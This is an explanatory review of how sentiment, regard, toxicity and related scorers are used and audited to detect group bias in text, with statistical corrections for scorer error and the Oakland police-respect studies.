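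VADER's scores correlated less strongly with regard than the human sentiment labels did, because VADER also makes mistakes about sentiment. Even 0.54 may be too favourable to VADER, because the researchers chose only sentences that it scored as positive or negative. That excluded sentences in which it detects no sentiment, like the one about 15 years as a pimp.

### The first regard classifier

Sheng and colleagues used their labelled sentences to fine-tune BERT to predict regard. They trained it on 212 sentences, compared versions of it on 60 and ran the final test on 30. They report an accuracy of 79% on the test sentences, compared with 57% for VADER and 50% for TextBlob when those tools' sentiment labels were treated as predictions of regard. The lead over VADER is large, but because the test used only 30 sentences, the classifier's true accuracy on such sentences could plausibly be anywhere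 from about 62% to 90%, by a standard calculation.

They then had GPT-2 write 500 texts for each group and type of prompt. The regard classifier found larger gaps between groups in the share of negative texts than VADER did. For both types of prompt, texts about Black and gay people were more negative than those about white and straight people. Respect prompts led to more negative texts about men, while occupation prompts led to more negative texts about women, whose job was often given as "prostitute". The human labels also showed larger gaps for regard than for sentiment, so the classifier's mistakes probably don't explain the whole difference.

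The 2020 follow-up used an improved version that takes the majority vote of three BERT classifiers and was 80% accurate on test sentences. The researchers also compared its average score for each group with the average human label under four prompting conditions, and found a correlation of 0.69. This correlation matters more than single-sentence accuracy for research on bias, which usually compares group averages. It suggests that the classifier can detect large differences between groups but may put similar groups in the wrong order.

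### Why template sentences are not enough

The classifier's training sentences all started with one of ten openings and were originally about one of six groups. None were about Muslims or disabled people, for instance, and they lacked the varied structure of ordinary writing.

Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, tested the regard classifier and VADER on two collections of supposed common knowledge, GenericsKB and ConceptNet. People labelled more than 4,500 statements from these as prejudiced, favourable or neutral towards a group. On GenericsKB, the regard classifier matched 61% of the human labels and VADER matched 70%. On ConceptNet, the figures were 75% and 83%. The regard classifier clearly lost its advantage in overall accuracy, although the labellers did not answer exactly the same question as in 2019 and their agreement with each other was modest.

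On GenericsKB, the classifier still caught 81% of the statements that people considered prejudiced, while VADER caught 43%. But only 33% of the statements the classifier marked as negative were prejudiced, compared with 54% for VADER. This makes the classifier more suitable for choosing texts that people should read than for calculating how many texts are prejudiced.

*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) reports scores for 1,000 Wikipedia passages with male or female pronouns. Sentiment did not differ significantly by gender, but a regard classifier gave the female passages higher scores. The survey attributes this mostly to bias in the classifier. That is plausible, but nobody labelled the passages for regard, so they may really have presented the women more favourably.

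Researchers have dealt with these limits in different ways. Dhamala, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *BOLD*, calculated regard only for men, women, African Americans and European Americans, because the classifier's training data covered so few groups. *AccessEval* (2025) applies the regard measure to chatbot answers about disability, alongside VADER and a language model that judges qualities such as relevance and completeness. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) uses a classifier trained on the 2019 data and subtracts the negative-regard score of a Wikipedia text on the same subject, so that a model isn't penalised for describing grim history.

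### A classifier trained on web text

Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, built a replacement at IBM that learned from ordinary web pages. They proceeded as follows:

1. They listed 97 identity terms in ten categories, including nationality, religion, disability and economic status.
2. They collected sentences containing these terms from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages.
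3. They removed sentences in which the term did not refer to people, such as those about blind dates or Asian cuisine. A small classifier did this after learning from labels by the language model Mixtral.
4. They had a smaller version of Mixtral label the regard for the people in question as positive, negative or neutral, using about 50,000 sentences per term. The instructions generally followed the 2019 criteria.
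5. They trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, to predict Mixtral's labels. It is much cheaper to run than Mixtral, so it can score very large collections of text.

Regard labels describe the attitude towards a particular group, so they can distinguish sentences that a word count would treat alike. For example, "white" and "racist" both appear in a statement that not every white person is racist and in a report that three white men made racist comments while attacking someone. The regard label is neutral for the statement and negative for the report. This partly solves the problem with Gopher's low sentiment for "White", because the word's association with discussions of racism no longer lowers the score by itself.

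The classifier's F1 score was 0.91 with micro-averaging and 0.82 with macro-averaging. Micro-averaging counts every sentence equally, so the most common label has the most influence. Macro-averaging counts each label equally, so the lower macro score suggests that the classifier does worse on rarer labels. That is a drawback for research on bias, because negative sentences were a minority for every racial group in the web text.

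A bigger weakness is that these scores measure agreement with Mixtral, not with people. Mixtral produced the training labels, and two versions of Mixtral checked the test labels. If Mixtral too often labels sentences about Muslims as critical, RoBERTa will learn to do the same, and the test will count those errors as correct. Udagawa and colleagues acknowledge that Mixtral may be biased and suggest collecting labels from a varied group of people or models. They compared their method with human judgement for the step that removes irrelevant sentences and found moderate agreement, but they report no such check for regard. The classifier was trained on far more varied writing than its predecessor, but its accuracy by human standards is unknown.

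### Toxicity, stance, politeness and hedging

Researchers use several measures, including regard, alongside sentiment or instead of it. Each measure detects different problems in a staff appraisal or a chatbot's advice.

Toxicity is abusive, disrespectful or otherwise harmful language. In an appraisal, a toxicity scorer should catch "He is a useless idiot", but it would probably miss "She copes well with simple tasks", which is polite but belittling. Toxicity scorers rarely flag calm prose. Dhamala and colleagues found that fewer than 0.5% of their texts from language models and Wikipedia were toxic, although their scorer missed about a third of the texts that people considered toxic.

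Stance is whether a text is for or against something, such as a policy, a person or a proposal. *Cross-Target Stance Detection* (2024) gives the example "I'm glad that Donald Trump lost the election", which has a positive tone but a negative stance towards Trump. *Stance Detection* (2023) defines stance as how someone would answer a proposition. In an appraisal, the proposition might be that the employee deserves a promotion. "She is a joy to work with, but I would not promote her yet" has a warm tone and shows fairly high regard for her, but its stance is against the promotion. Measuring stance would also show whether a chatbot advises women against asking for a pay rise more often than it advises men against it, even if it sounds encouraging.

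Sentiment is a poor guide to stance. In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) had people label the sentiment and stance of more than 4,000 tweets on five controversial topics. They then predicted stance from the human sentiment labels, using the conversion rule that worked best for each topic. The F1 score averaged only 0.53 across the topics, compared with 0.58 for a simple program that learned from the tweets' wording.

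Politeness is how considerate the wording is to the reader. "Could you please send your reports on time?" and "Send your reports on time" make the same request, but the first is more polite. A politeness score could show that a chatbot gives curt orders to users who write in a certain dialect and friendly suggestions to everyone else. Researchers have measured respect, a similar quality, in how police officers speak to drivers. But politeness doesn't guarantee good treatment, because a chatbot can politely give one group worse advice.

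Hedging is wording that makes a claim less definite, such as "may", "seems" or "I think". A word list would probably give "He can lead a project" and "She may be able to lead a project" about the same score, although the second is a weaker recommendation. A measure of hedging would show which managers consistently hedge more when praising one group, but not whether they had a good reason, such as having worked with the employee for only a month.

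## Scorers that treat groups differently and how to correct for their errors

Matched pairs can test scorers as well as language models. "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated" express the same sentiment, so a scorer that rates them differently is reacting to the child's gender. Most scorers tested this way give different scores for at least some identity terms. The differences are usually small, but occasionally they are large enough that a neutral sentence is scored as very negative.

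### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

The best-known collection of matched pairs for scorers is the Equity Evaluation Corpus, from *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. It contains 8,640 short English sentences built from 11 templates. Seven templates include an emotion word, as in "The conversation with Amanda was heartbreaking", and four do not, as in "I saw Amanda in the market". Each sentence refers to a person either by a phrase such as "my mother" or by one of 40 first names, half of them typically African American and half typically European American.

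The 219 "systems" were entries in a 2018 competition for scoring tweets. Fifty teams took part, and most submitted several entries. Each entry measured anger, fear, joy, sadness or sentiment on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 36 measured sentiment. The organisers had the teams run their entries on the corpus without telling them what it was for. The table shows how many entries gave one group consistently higher scores.

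| Scored quality | Higher for women | Higher for men | Neither | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 22 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 29 | 3 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 | 35 | 5 | 6 |

Of the entries, 76% favoured one gender and 85% favoured one race. Most entries detected more anger, fear and sadness, and less joy, in sentences with African American names, which follows a stereotype. The results for gender are more mixed, though most sentiment entries rated sentences about women as more positive.

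The average differences were small, at most 0.03, but the largest for a single pair was 0.34, in the gender test. On a scale from -1 to +1, an average of 0.03 becomes 0.06, which is half of the 0.12 gap in the invented company's appraisals. One word should affect the score less in a long appraisal than in a six-word sentence, but an appraisal may repeat "she" or "he" twenty times. The differences also tended to be larger in sentences without emotion words, which is a concern for factual writing such as police reports and medical notes.

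Most entries in the "neither" columns did badly on real tweets. When they measured emotions, changing the gender typically moved their scores by about 0.04, more than for the biased entries, but the scores rose in some pairs and fell in others. These errors partly cancel out in comparisons of large groups, but they make individual scores less reliable.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad could not say what caused the bias in most entries, because the teams had used many different word lists and training texts. But a simple classifier of their own, trained only on the competition's labelled tweets, showed a small bias, so those tweets were probably one source.

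### Queer, disabled and older people

In *Potential Pitfalls With Automatic Sentiment Analysis*, Ungless, Ross and Belle (2023) tested three commercial scorers (from Google, Amazon and IBM) and three word-list programs (VADER, AFINN and LIWC) on 29,472 sentences about people of different sexualities and genders. The researchers expected lower scores for queer people, but only LIWC gave them lower scores overall. Google's scores averaged -0.22 for queer people and -0.25 for others, and IBM's averaged -0.41 and -0.44.

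LIWC's word list gives no negative values to the identity terms in the test. Its bias arises because it scores a text by the share of its words that are positive. Sentences about queer people tend to be longer, because writers rarely specify that someone is straight, and each extra identity term makes the positive words a smaller share of the sentence.

The overall averages hid differences between groups of queer people. Google's service scored queer women lower than queer men (-0.25 versus -0.20), and IBM's scored transgender women and men lower than people described as queer and cisgender (-0.51 versus -0.45). Several scorers gave inflated scores to "same gender loving", a term some Black people use for themselves, apparently because the scorers counted "loving" as a positive word.

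Google's and Amazon's services also showed signs of a superficial correction. Adding "gay", "queer" or "straight" to a sentence did not change Google's score, but adding less common terms did. Amazon's service ignored a slightly different set of words. Ungless and colleagues infer that both companies had set their scorers to ignore a list of common identity terms. They had no inside information, but it is hard to think of another reason why so many different words would produce identical scores.

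The results for disability are much clearer. Venkit and Wilson (2021), in *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis*, used TextBlob to score sentences beginning "My neighbour is a". The sentence scored 0 when it ended with "tall person", -0.16 with "black person" and -0.50 with "blind person". They also tested DistilBERT, a small transformer classifier, on sentences such as "I am a deaf student". The average score was about -1.0 for sentences with disability terms and +0.6 for the same sentences with terms for people without disabilities.

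VADER's average score for most of the neutral templates was -0.31 with clinical terms for disabilities and 0 with terms for people without disabilities. Whether all of this gap is bias is debatable, since "depression", an unpleasant condition, was one of the clinical terms that lowered the score most, but a neutral sentence about a blind student describes nothing negative.

Low scores for online posts about disability could mean that people write unkindly about it, or that the scorers are biased. Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, separated the two explanations by changing only the words for the group in real Twitter and Reddit posts. According to Fetzer (2023), in *Trained AI models exhibit learned disability bias, IST researchers say*, the researchers concluded that most of the bias came from the scorers, not the conversations.

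Díaz, Johnson and colleagues tested for age bias using 121 sentences from a community of older bloggers, such as "We live in a culture that deliberately hides and ignores older folks" (*Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, 2018). They replaced "old" with "young" and ran both versions through 15 scorers. They report that the "young" versions were 66% more likely to get a positive score. But only four scorers individually showed a significant increase, and the 66% comes from a statistical model in which it applies to word-list scorers. For scorers that learned from labelled examples, the same model implies almost no difference (1.66 × 0.59 = 0.98).

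Díaz and colleagues then trained two classifiers to find where such a bias could come from. They trained the first on more than a million tweets, and it gave "young" sentences an average probability of 0.59 of being positive, compared with 0.52 for "old" ones. They trained the second on the same tweets except for 13,781 that contained "old" or "young". Its averages were 0.57 and 0.56, so nearly all of the bias had come from about 1% of the training tweets.

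### Errors that depend on who wrote the text

All of these tests change which person a sentence mentions. A scorer can also make more mistakes on text that members of a group write, even if the text never names the group. This matters, for example, when comparing complaints from different customers or when doctors' notes quote patients.

VADER can misread criticism written in African American English, a dialect whose grammar allows two negative words to express one negation, as in "The food there ain't never good". VADER applies its negation rule once for each negative word, so the second reverses the effect of the first and the sentence gets a positive score of +0.26. "The food there is never good", which means the same thing, scores -0.34.

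Vocabulary can cause similar mistakes. Ungless and colleagues point out that a word list may leave out a dialect's terms, or rely on ratings from people who don't use those terms. "Sickening", for instance, is high praise among some queer people, particularly Black and Latino ones. Such errors are separate from the prejudice that language models can show against speakers of African American English when making decisions about them.

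*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* tested whether scorers misread one gender more often, using 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a site where people label their own posts with a mood. Nine scorers, including VADER and several transformers, mistook negative posts for positive ones, and positive posts for negative ones, more often when men had written them. The error rate was not significantly higher for women in any test. Nine small language models that anyone can download showed the same pattern, although the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance and call it exploratory.

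Men's writing may contain fewer clues to what they feel, which could explain some of the scorers' errors. In a separate collection of 1,001 descriptions of emotional events, human labellers chose the wrong emotion for 27.8% of men's descriptions and 23.6% of women's. Comparing men and women using the scores would be misleading whatever causes the errors.

The study gives a formula for the false difference this creates. If a scorer misses a share *e* of women's negative posts and *e* + Δ of men's, and both groups are equally negative, women will appear more negative by a factor of

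(1 - *e*) / (1 - *e* - Δ)

A scorer that misses 30% of women's negative posts and 37% of men's would make women appear 11% more negative than men, since 0.70 / 0.63 = 1.11. The false difference was more than 10% in 48% of the combinations of scorer and mood, and the largest was about 50%. These figures compare a group of only women with a group of only men, and the false differences between mixed groups would be smaller.

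The direction of a result can depend on the scorer. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How politics can distort the analysis of sentiment on Twitter* describes research on how the positivity of tweets changes with users' age. Positivity drops sharply after 50 when measured with the LIWC word list, but keeps rising until 65 when measured with another list, NRC. Most of the inconsistency came from words related to politics.

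### Newer tests and current models

Test sentences built from templates are easy to control but sound unnatural. In *BTC-SAM*, Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025) had language models write more varied sentences and then rewrite each one for other groups. They tested 14 popular sentiment models and counted a failure when changing the group changed a model's label or moved its score by more than 0.2.

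| Groups compared | Share of tests failed |
|---|---|
| Disability | 20.5% |
| Sexual orientation | 17.2% |
| Religion | 17.0% |
| Nationality | 14.4% |
| Race | 11.2% |
| Age | 11.0% |
| Gender | 5.8% |

The low figure for gender is partly due to the test design. A gender test compares two versions of a sentence, while a nationality test can compare five, and one mismatch fails the test. On the Equity Evaluation Corpus, the same models failed 4.7% of the gender tests and 7.2% of the race tests.

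Rewording a sentence sometimes exposed a bias that the original wording had not. One sentence about a man or woman immersed in coding produced no detectable difference in scores between the two until the researchers had a language model rearrange its clauses. A scorer that passes a template test may therefore still be biased on ordinary prose, and researchers can't correct real results simply by subtracting the bias measured on templates.

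Language models also write faulty tests. One model changed a Christian Sunday school teacher into a Muslim teacher at a made-up "Friday school". In another test, a Christian athlete went to a basketball tournament, a Jewish one to the Maccabiah Games and a Muslim one to a kabaddi tournament, so any difference in score could be due to the sport. Two of the researchers read the sentences and removed 635 invalid tests that automatic filters had missed.

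Scorers for other languages can have the same problem. For *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, Das, Guha and Semaan (2025) made 38 Bengali scorers by fine-tuning two BERT models on each of 19 datasets. Of these scorers, 61% favoured men and 24% favoured women. For religion, 61% favoured Muslims and 24% favoured Hindus, and for nationality, 50% favoured Bangladeshis and 26% favoured Indians.

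Some of the test sentences contained no identity terms. Bangladeshis usually call water "pani" and Indian Bengalis call it "jol". On a scale from 0 to 1, one scorer gave the sentence "Water is an important element of the environment" 0.98 when it used "pani" and 0.11 when it used "jol".

Comparing numerical scores identified 76% to 85% of the scorers as biased on each dimension, but comparing labels identified only 24% to 32%. Das and colleagues recommend numerical scores because they are more sensitive. That is sensible for finding any bias at all, but someone who plans to compare shares of negative texts needs to know whether the labels change.

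The bias was also hard to predict from the training data. Two of the datasets produced scorers that favoured women when combined with a multilingual BERT model, but men when combined with a BERT model made for Bengali. Researchers therefore have to test the finished scorer and can't rely on inspecting the dataset and model it was built from.

Large language models still treat groups differently when they rate text. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer ten questions about each of 5,990 social media comments. The questions were about hate speech, although one was about sentiment. People had already rated the same comments, so the researchers could use those ratings to estimate where each comment fell on a scale of hatefulness.

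They then estimated how readily each model called comments hateful in general, and whether this changed with the group that a comment was about. In simplified form, their statistical model is

log-odds of a more hateful rating = hatefulness of the comment - difficulty of the question - threshold of the model - adjustment for the group

If a model applied the same threshold to every group, all its adjustments would be zero. Across nine models and 14 groups, 82 of the 126 adjustments differed significantly from zero. Even at 10%, the loosest significance level the study used, chance would account for only about 13.

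All nine models labeled comments about Muslims hateful more readily than the human scale predicted, and most did the same for comments about Jewish people. They generally labeled comments about gay people hateful less readily than predicted. For comments about Black people, the more capable models applied the label less readily and the less capable ones more readily, so greater capability did not remove the difference.

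The people who set the scale may have been too lenient about hostility towards Muslims, so these differences are not necessarily the models' mistakes. The comments were also not matched pairs, so those about different groups may have differed in ways that the human ratings missed. But anyone who used these models to compare hostility towards Muslims and gay people would get a different answer from someone who used the human ratings.

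### What these errors do to a comparison

Suppose that a share *p* of a group's texts is truly negative. A scorer with sensitivity *Se* and specificity *Sp* correctly marks *Se* × *p* of the texts as negative and wrongly marks (1 - *Sp*) × (1 - *p*). The share that it reports is therefore

observed share = *Se* × *p* + (1 - *Sp*)(1 - *p*)

The table applies this formula to two groups, with a sensitivity of 0.8 throughout.

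| Specificity for A and B | True shares for A and B | Observed shares for A and B | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.90 | 30% and 20% | 31% and 24% | Shrinks from 10 points to 7 |
| 0.90 and 0.80 | 20% and 20% | 24% and 32% | A false gap of 8 points appears |
| 0.90 and 0.81 | 30% and 20% | 31% and 31% | A real gap of 10 points disappears |

When the error rates are the same for both groups, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by (*Se* + *Sp* - 1), which is 0.7 in the first row. The observed gap is then too small but in the right direction. When the error rates differ, the observed gap can be too large, too small or in the wrong direction.

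Differences in specificity usually distort comparisons between groups more than differences in sensitivity, because most texts are not negative. If 20% of each group's texts are truly negative, a 10-point difference in specificity creates a false gap of 8 points between the groups' measured rates of negative texts, while a 10-point difference in sensitivity creates a gap of only 2 points. Scoring words like "blind" as negative is therefore especially harmful, since it causes false alarms among texts that contain no criticism, which are the large majority.

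Average scores have the same problem. If a scorer rates one group's texts 0.05 too low and the other group's texts correctly, the measured gap between their averages is wrong by 0.05, however many texts the researchers score.

### Masking identity terms

The easiest remedy is to keep identity terms from affecting the score. The invented company could replace "deaf" with a neutral placeholder and all names with "the employee" before scoring its appraisals. If the scorer uses a word list, the company could instead delete the value for "deaf". Ungless and colleagues recommend checking such lists for relevant terms and editing them where possible.

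Masking works best when a few known words cause the error. It fails when the list of words is incomplete, as Google's and Amazon's apparently were, or when the writing signals the group in other ways, as "pani" and "jol" do. It doesn't help with errors on text that members of a group write, since those errors usually come from grammar and vocabulary.

Masking also removes information. A scorer is less likely to recognise "sickening" as praise if the words showing that the text is about drag performers are masked. If the list includes slurs, masking can hide the hostility the researcher is looking for. Removing examples from the training text, as Díaz and colleagues did, has a similar drawback because the classifier no longer learns how people use those words. It also leaves in stereotypes that people express without saying "old" or "young".

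Switching to another kind of scorer is not a reliable solution either. *Uncovering Political Bias in Emotion Inference Models* (2024) suggests word lists as a more politically neutral alternative to trained models. That may be good advice for texts about politicians, but VADER and TextBlob, which both use word lists, did badly on disability. Word lists do have the advantage that anyone can look up the values and change them.

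### Labelling a sample from each group

The only way to learn how often a scorer is wrong about a particular set of texts is to have people label a random sample of them. The sample should include enough texts from each group to estimate the scorer's error rate for that group. The labellers shouldn't see the scorer's results, and they shouldn't know which group a text belongs to if that can be hidden.

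Estimating a scorer's sensitivity and specificity for each group takes many labels. Suppose that people label 200 texts from a group and find 40 negative ones. If the scorer catches 32 of the 40, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, but with so few negative texts the true figure could plausibly be from about 68% to 92%. The specificity estimate is more precise because it comes from the other 160 texts, but if it is 90%, it still has a margin of error of about 5 points. For this precision, a study of two groups needs 400 labels, and one that also separates men from women within each group needs 800.

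The researchers could also use the labels alone, without the scorer. If 40 of a group's 200 labeled texts are negative, they would estimate that 20% of the group's texts are negative, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points. The margin for the gap between two such groups would be nearly 8 points, so this method would detect only fairly large gaps.

Labels can't correct a bias that the labellers share with the scorer. If the labellers also misread men's writing, or think any appraisal mentioning deafness sounds negative, the scorer's errors will be counted as correct. Asking members of the group to label some of the texts can reveal this problem, but it doesn't settle who is right when labellers disagree.

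### Working backwards from the observed share

If researchers know the scorer's error rates for each group, they can rearrange the formula to estimate the true share:

*p* = (observed share + *Sp* - 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* - 1)

In the example with the false gap, group B has an observed share of 32%, a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.8. Its corrected share is (0.32 - 0.20) / 0.60, or 20%. Group A's is (0.24 - 0.10) / 0.70, which is also 20%, so the false gap disappears. Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

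This method requires only the observed shares and the error rates, so researchers can apply it to published results even when the texts are unavailable. But it is very sensitive to mistakes in the error rates. If group B's specificity were estimated at 0.84 from the labelled sample instead of 0.80, the corrected share would be 25% instead of 20%, leaving a false gap of 5 points.

The correction becomes useless as *Se* + *Sp* approaches 1, the point at which the scorer is no better than guessing. With a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.6, a one-point error in the observed share becomes a ten-point error in the estimate. The formula can also give impossible answers. An observed share of 8% with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 gives an estimate of about -3%. A negative estimate usually means the error rates came from a different kind of text.

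### Combining a few labels with many scores

A newer approach, called prediction-powered inference, uses the scorer's results for all the texts and a random labelled sample to correct them. The basic version has three steps:

1. Calculate the share of all the group's texts that the scorer marks as negative.
2. In the labelled sample, subtract the share that the scorer marks as negative from the share that people mark as negative.
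3. Add this difference to the result of the first step.

Suppose a hospital has 5,000 notes about each of the two groups with the false gap. The scorer marks 32% of group B's notes as negative. In a typical sample of 200 of these notes, the scorer marks 64 as negative and people mark 40, a difference of -12 percentage points. Adding this difference to 32% gives a corrected share of 20%. For group A, the scorer marks 24% of all the notes and 48 of the 200 in the sample, while people again mark 40. The difference is -4 points, so the corrected share is also 20%.

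Each group needs its own correction. If the hospital combined the two samples, it would find an average difference of -8 points and subtract 8 from both shares. The results would be 16% and 24%, which would leave the whole false gap in place.

Unlike working backwards, this method doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and it can also correct average scores. How much it improves on the labels alone depends on the scorer. The table shows approximate margins of error for one group in the hospital example if 20% of its notes are truly negative.

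| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 200 labels alone | 5.5 points |
| 200 labels and a scorer with *Se* 0.80 and *Sp* 0.90 | 5 points |
| 200 labels and a scorer with *Se* 0.95 and *Sp* 0.97 | 3 points |
| 200 labels and a scorer with *Se* 0.50 and *Sp* 0.70 | 8 points |

A mediocre scorer improves the estimate only slightly, and a bad one makes it worse than if the researchers had ignored the scorer. More advanced versions of the method avoid this by giving an inaccurate scorer less weight.

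Design-based estimators follow the same principle but let researchers choose some texts for labelling more often than others. The hospital might label one in ten of the notes that the scorer marks as negative and one in fifty of the rest. Each correction from the first set then counts ten times and each from the second fifty times, so the sample still represents all the notes. Researchers can use the corrected values in a regression, for example to compare patients with the same diagnosis.

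These estimators make no assumptions about why the scorer is wrong, but they depend on how the researchers chose the texts to label. If the labellers skipped long or confusing notes, or if some notes had no chance of selection, the correction may be wrong for those notes. The correction can also go out of date. A hospital that labels notes from 2025 and applies the correction to notes from 2026 assumes that neither its doctors' writing nor the scorer has changed. A company that runs a commercial scorer may update it without notice.

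## Finding unequal treatment in text written by people

Researchers who study existing documents can't use matched pairs, so they must compare texts about different people and account for differences in those people's situations. How well they do this largely determines whether a gap in sentiment between groups is evidence of unequal treatment.

### From a gap to an estimate

Researchers usually learn each person's group from records kept for another purpose, such as police forms or hospital registrations, and these are often incomplete. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* (Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues, 2025) covers 18,646 patients who gave birth at two US hospitals, and 45% of the data on race and ethnicity were missing. The researchers filled the gaps with estimates based on patients' names and neighbourhoods.

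Random mistakes in such estimates make a real gap look smaller, because each group then includes some members of the other. Systematic mistakes can create a false gap. For example, if the method classified many white patients from poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods as Black, part of the measured gap could be due to poverty.

The next step is to hold other circumstances constant, usually with a regression. In its simplest form, a regression for traffic stops looks like this:

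score = baseline + *b* × (1 for a Black driver, 0 for a white driver) + *c* × (driver's age)

The computer finds the values of *b* and *c* that fit the scores best. The coefficient *b* is the average difference in score between Black and white drivers of the same age. Researchers can add more circumstances to the formula, but *b* measures how officers respond to race only if the researchers choose the right circumstances.

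Choosing them involves the same dilemma as the two departments in the invented company. Suppose officers are less polite during searches and search Black drivers more often. Adding searches to the formula then moves *b* closer to zero. This adjustment makes the comparison fairer if officers searched only cars in which they could see a weapon. But if they searched Black drivers on weaker suspicion, the searches were unequal treatment too, and the adjustment hides the resulting loss of politeness.

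Some researchers choose similar texts for comparison instead of relying only on a regression. *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* (Xue, Chayko and Singh, 2026) compared 366 notes about patients whose gender identity falls outside the traditional categories with 388 notes about matched patients. Like regression, matching only accounts for the circumstances that researchers think to include.

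A different problem arises when one author writes many of the texts. If one curt manager wrote most of the women's appraisals in a company, the women's average would be low even if that manager was equally curt about men. Differences between writers can be large. Bilotta, Tonidandel and colleagues (2024) counted negative adjectives in doctors' notes for *Examining Linguistic Differences in Electronic Health Records for Diverse Patients With Diabetes*. They found that differences between physicians accounted for about 41% of the variation and differences between patients for only 7%. They excluded two physicians because they had written so many of the notes (16.5%).

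The usual solution is a mixed-effects model, a regression that includes an estimate of each author's typical score. It also avoids treating every text as independent evidence. Ten remarks from one conversation provide less evidence than ten remarks from ten conversations, because remarks from the same conversation are all affected by the same officer, driver and mood. A regression that ignores this will make the result look more certain than it is.

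### Respect in Oakland traffic stops

The best-known study of this kind, *Language from police body camera footage shows racial disparities in officer respect* (Voigt, Camp and colleagues, 2017), analysed transcripts of 981 traffic stops made by 245 police officers in Oakland, California, in April 2014. Of the drivers, 682 were Black and 299 were white. The 183 hours of recordings contained 36,738 usable utterances, meaning turns in which an officer spoke to the driver.

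The researchers first checked whether people could judge respect from the words alone. They gave 70 people a total of 414 utterances, along with whatever the driver had said just before. The raters didn't know the driver's race, and the researchers had removed names and places. At least ten people rated each utterance from 1 to 4 for how respectful, polite, friendly, formal and impartial the officer was.

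The ratings were reasonably consistent. Language addressed to Black drivers was rated lower on all five qualities, including by 0.23 points for respect and 0.26 for impartiality. Because the five qualities overlap, the researchers combined them statistically into two scores, Respect and Formality. Officers were equally formal with both groups but showed white drivers more Respect.

They then built a scorer to predict the two ratings from features of the wording, weighting each feature with a regression on the 414 rated utterances. Apologies, thanks, reassurance and concern for the driver's safety raised the Respect score. Stumbling over words and using informal titles such as "my man" lowered it.

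The Respect scorer explained about 26% of the variation in the human ratings, but people also disagreed with each other about single remarks. The scorer's typical error was 0.840, while an average rater differed from the others by 0.842. On Formality, its error was 0.882, compared with 0.764 for people. A Respect score is therefore a rough guide to one remark, but averages over thousands of remarks can still be useful as long as the scorer's errors don't depend on the driver's race.

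Finally, the researchers scored all 36,738 utterances. Their main regression adjusted for the driver's age and gender, the officer's race, whether there was a search, and whether the stop ended in a warning, a citation or an arrest. It also accounted for multiple utterances from the same stop and multiple stops by the same officer.

Officers still spoke more respectfully to white drivers than to Black drivers. The coefficient was 0.05 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.08), similar in size to those for the driver's age (0.07) and for a search (-0.08). Such a difference would be hard to notice in one utterance, but the average stop contained about 37 utterances. White drivers were 57% more likely than Black drivers to hear an utterance from the most respectful tenth, and Black drivers were 61% more likely to hear one from the least respectful tenth.

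Voigt and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- More serious offences: Oakland officers rated the severity of the offence for 869 stops. Severity did not predict respect, and adjusting for it barely changed the gap.
- Location: in 965 stops with a known location, neither the local crime rate nor the density of businesses was significantly related to respect.
- Searches and arrests: the results were essentially the same in the 781 stops that involved neither. This makes it unlikely that adjusting for searches hid or created the gap.
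- A few bad officers: among the 90 officers who stopped drivers of both races, the differences were spread fairly evenly around the average, with no small group of extreme officers to explain the result.

The drivers' own behaviour is harder to rule out. Voigt and colleagues accept that it may have contributed, but argue that it can't be the only cause. Their human raters saw what the driver had just said and still found a gap in respect. The gap also appeared in the first 5% of the interaction, before most drivers had said much. Officers became more respectful as stops went on, but almost twice as fast with white drivers, so later remarks may partly reflect how each conversation had started.

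The study doesn't show why officers spoke differently or that any particular officer was prejudiced. It covers one month in one city and analyzes only words, so an officer's tone of voice could have made the real difference larger or smaller. Stanford NLP's *PNAS 2017 Replication Code and Data* lets other researchers check the main calculations, but the videos are private.

### Testing whether training changed the officers' language

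Oakland's police department used these findings in a staff training course. One part of the course recommended five habits for traffic stops: greeting the driver, explaining the reason for the stop, offering reassurance, showing concern for safety, and using only formal titles such as "sir".

*Leveraging body-worn camera footage to assess the effects of training* (Camp, Voigt and colleagues, 2024) compared 313 stops from the four weeks before each officer's training with 302 from the four weeks after. Word patterns from the earlier research detected three of the five habits, with F1 scores of 0.99 for formal titles, 0.89 for concern about safety and 0.75 for reassurance. People identified the other two by hand, without knowing whether a stop came before or after the training.

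The average number of habits per stop rose from about 3 to 3.4. Officers offered reassurance and mentioned safety significantly more often, and the increase in explaining the stop was borderline significant. Greetings and formal titles did not become significantly more common. Officers had already introduced themselves in more than 80% of stops, so there was little room for improvement. The overall increase was also significant when stops of Black drivers were analyzed separately.

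The training may not have caused all of this. Of the 122 officers, 68 appeared only in stops from before the training or only in stops from after it, so part of the change could come from comparing different officers. When Camp and colleagues compared each officer's stops before the training with the same officer's stops after it, the change was no longer statistically significant. That analysis had little data, so it doesn't show that the training failed either.

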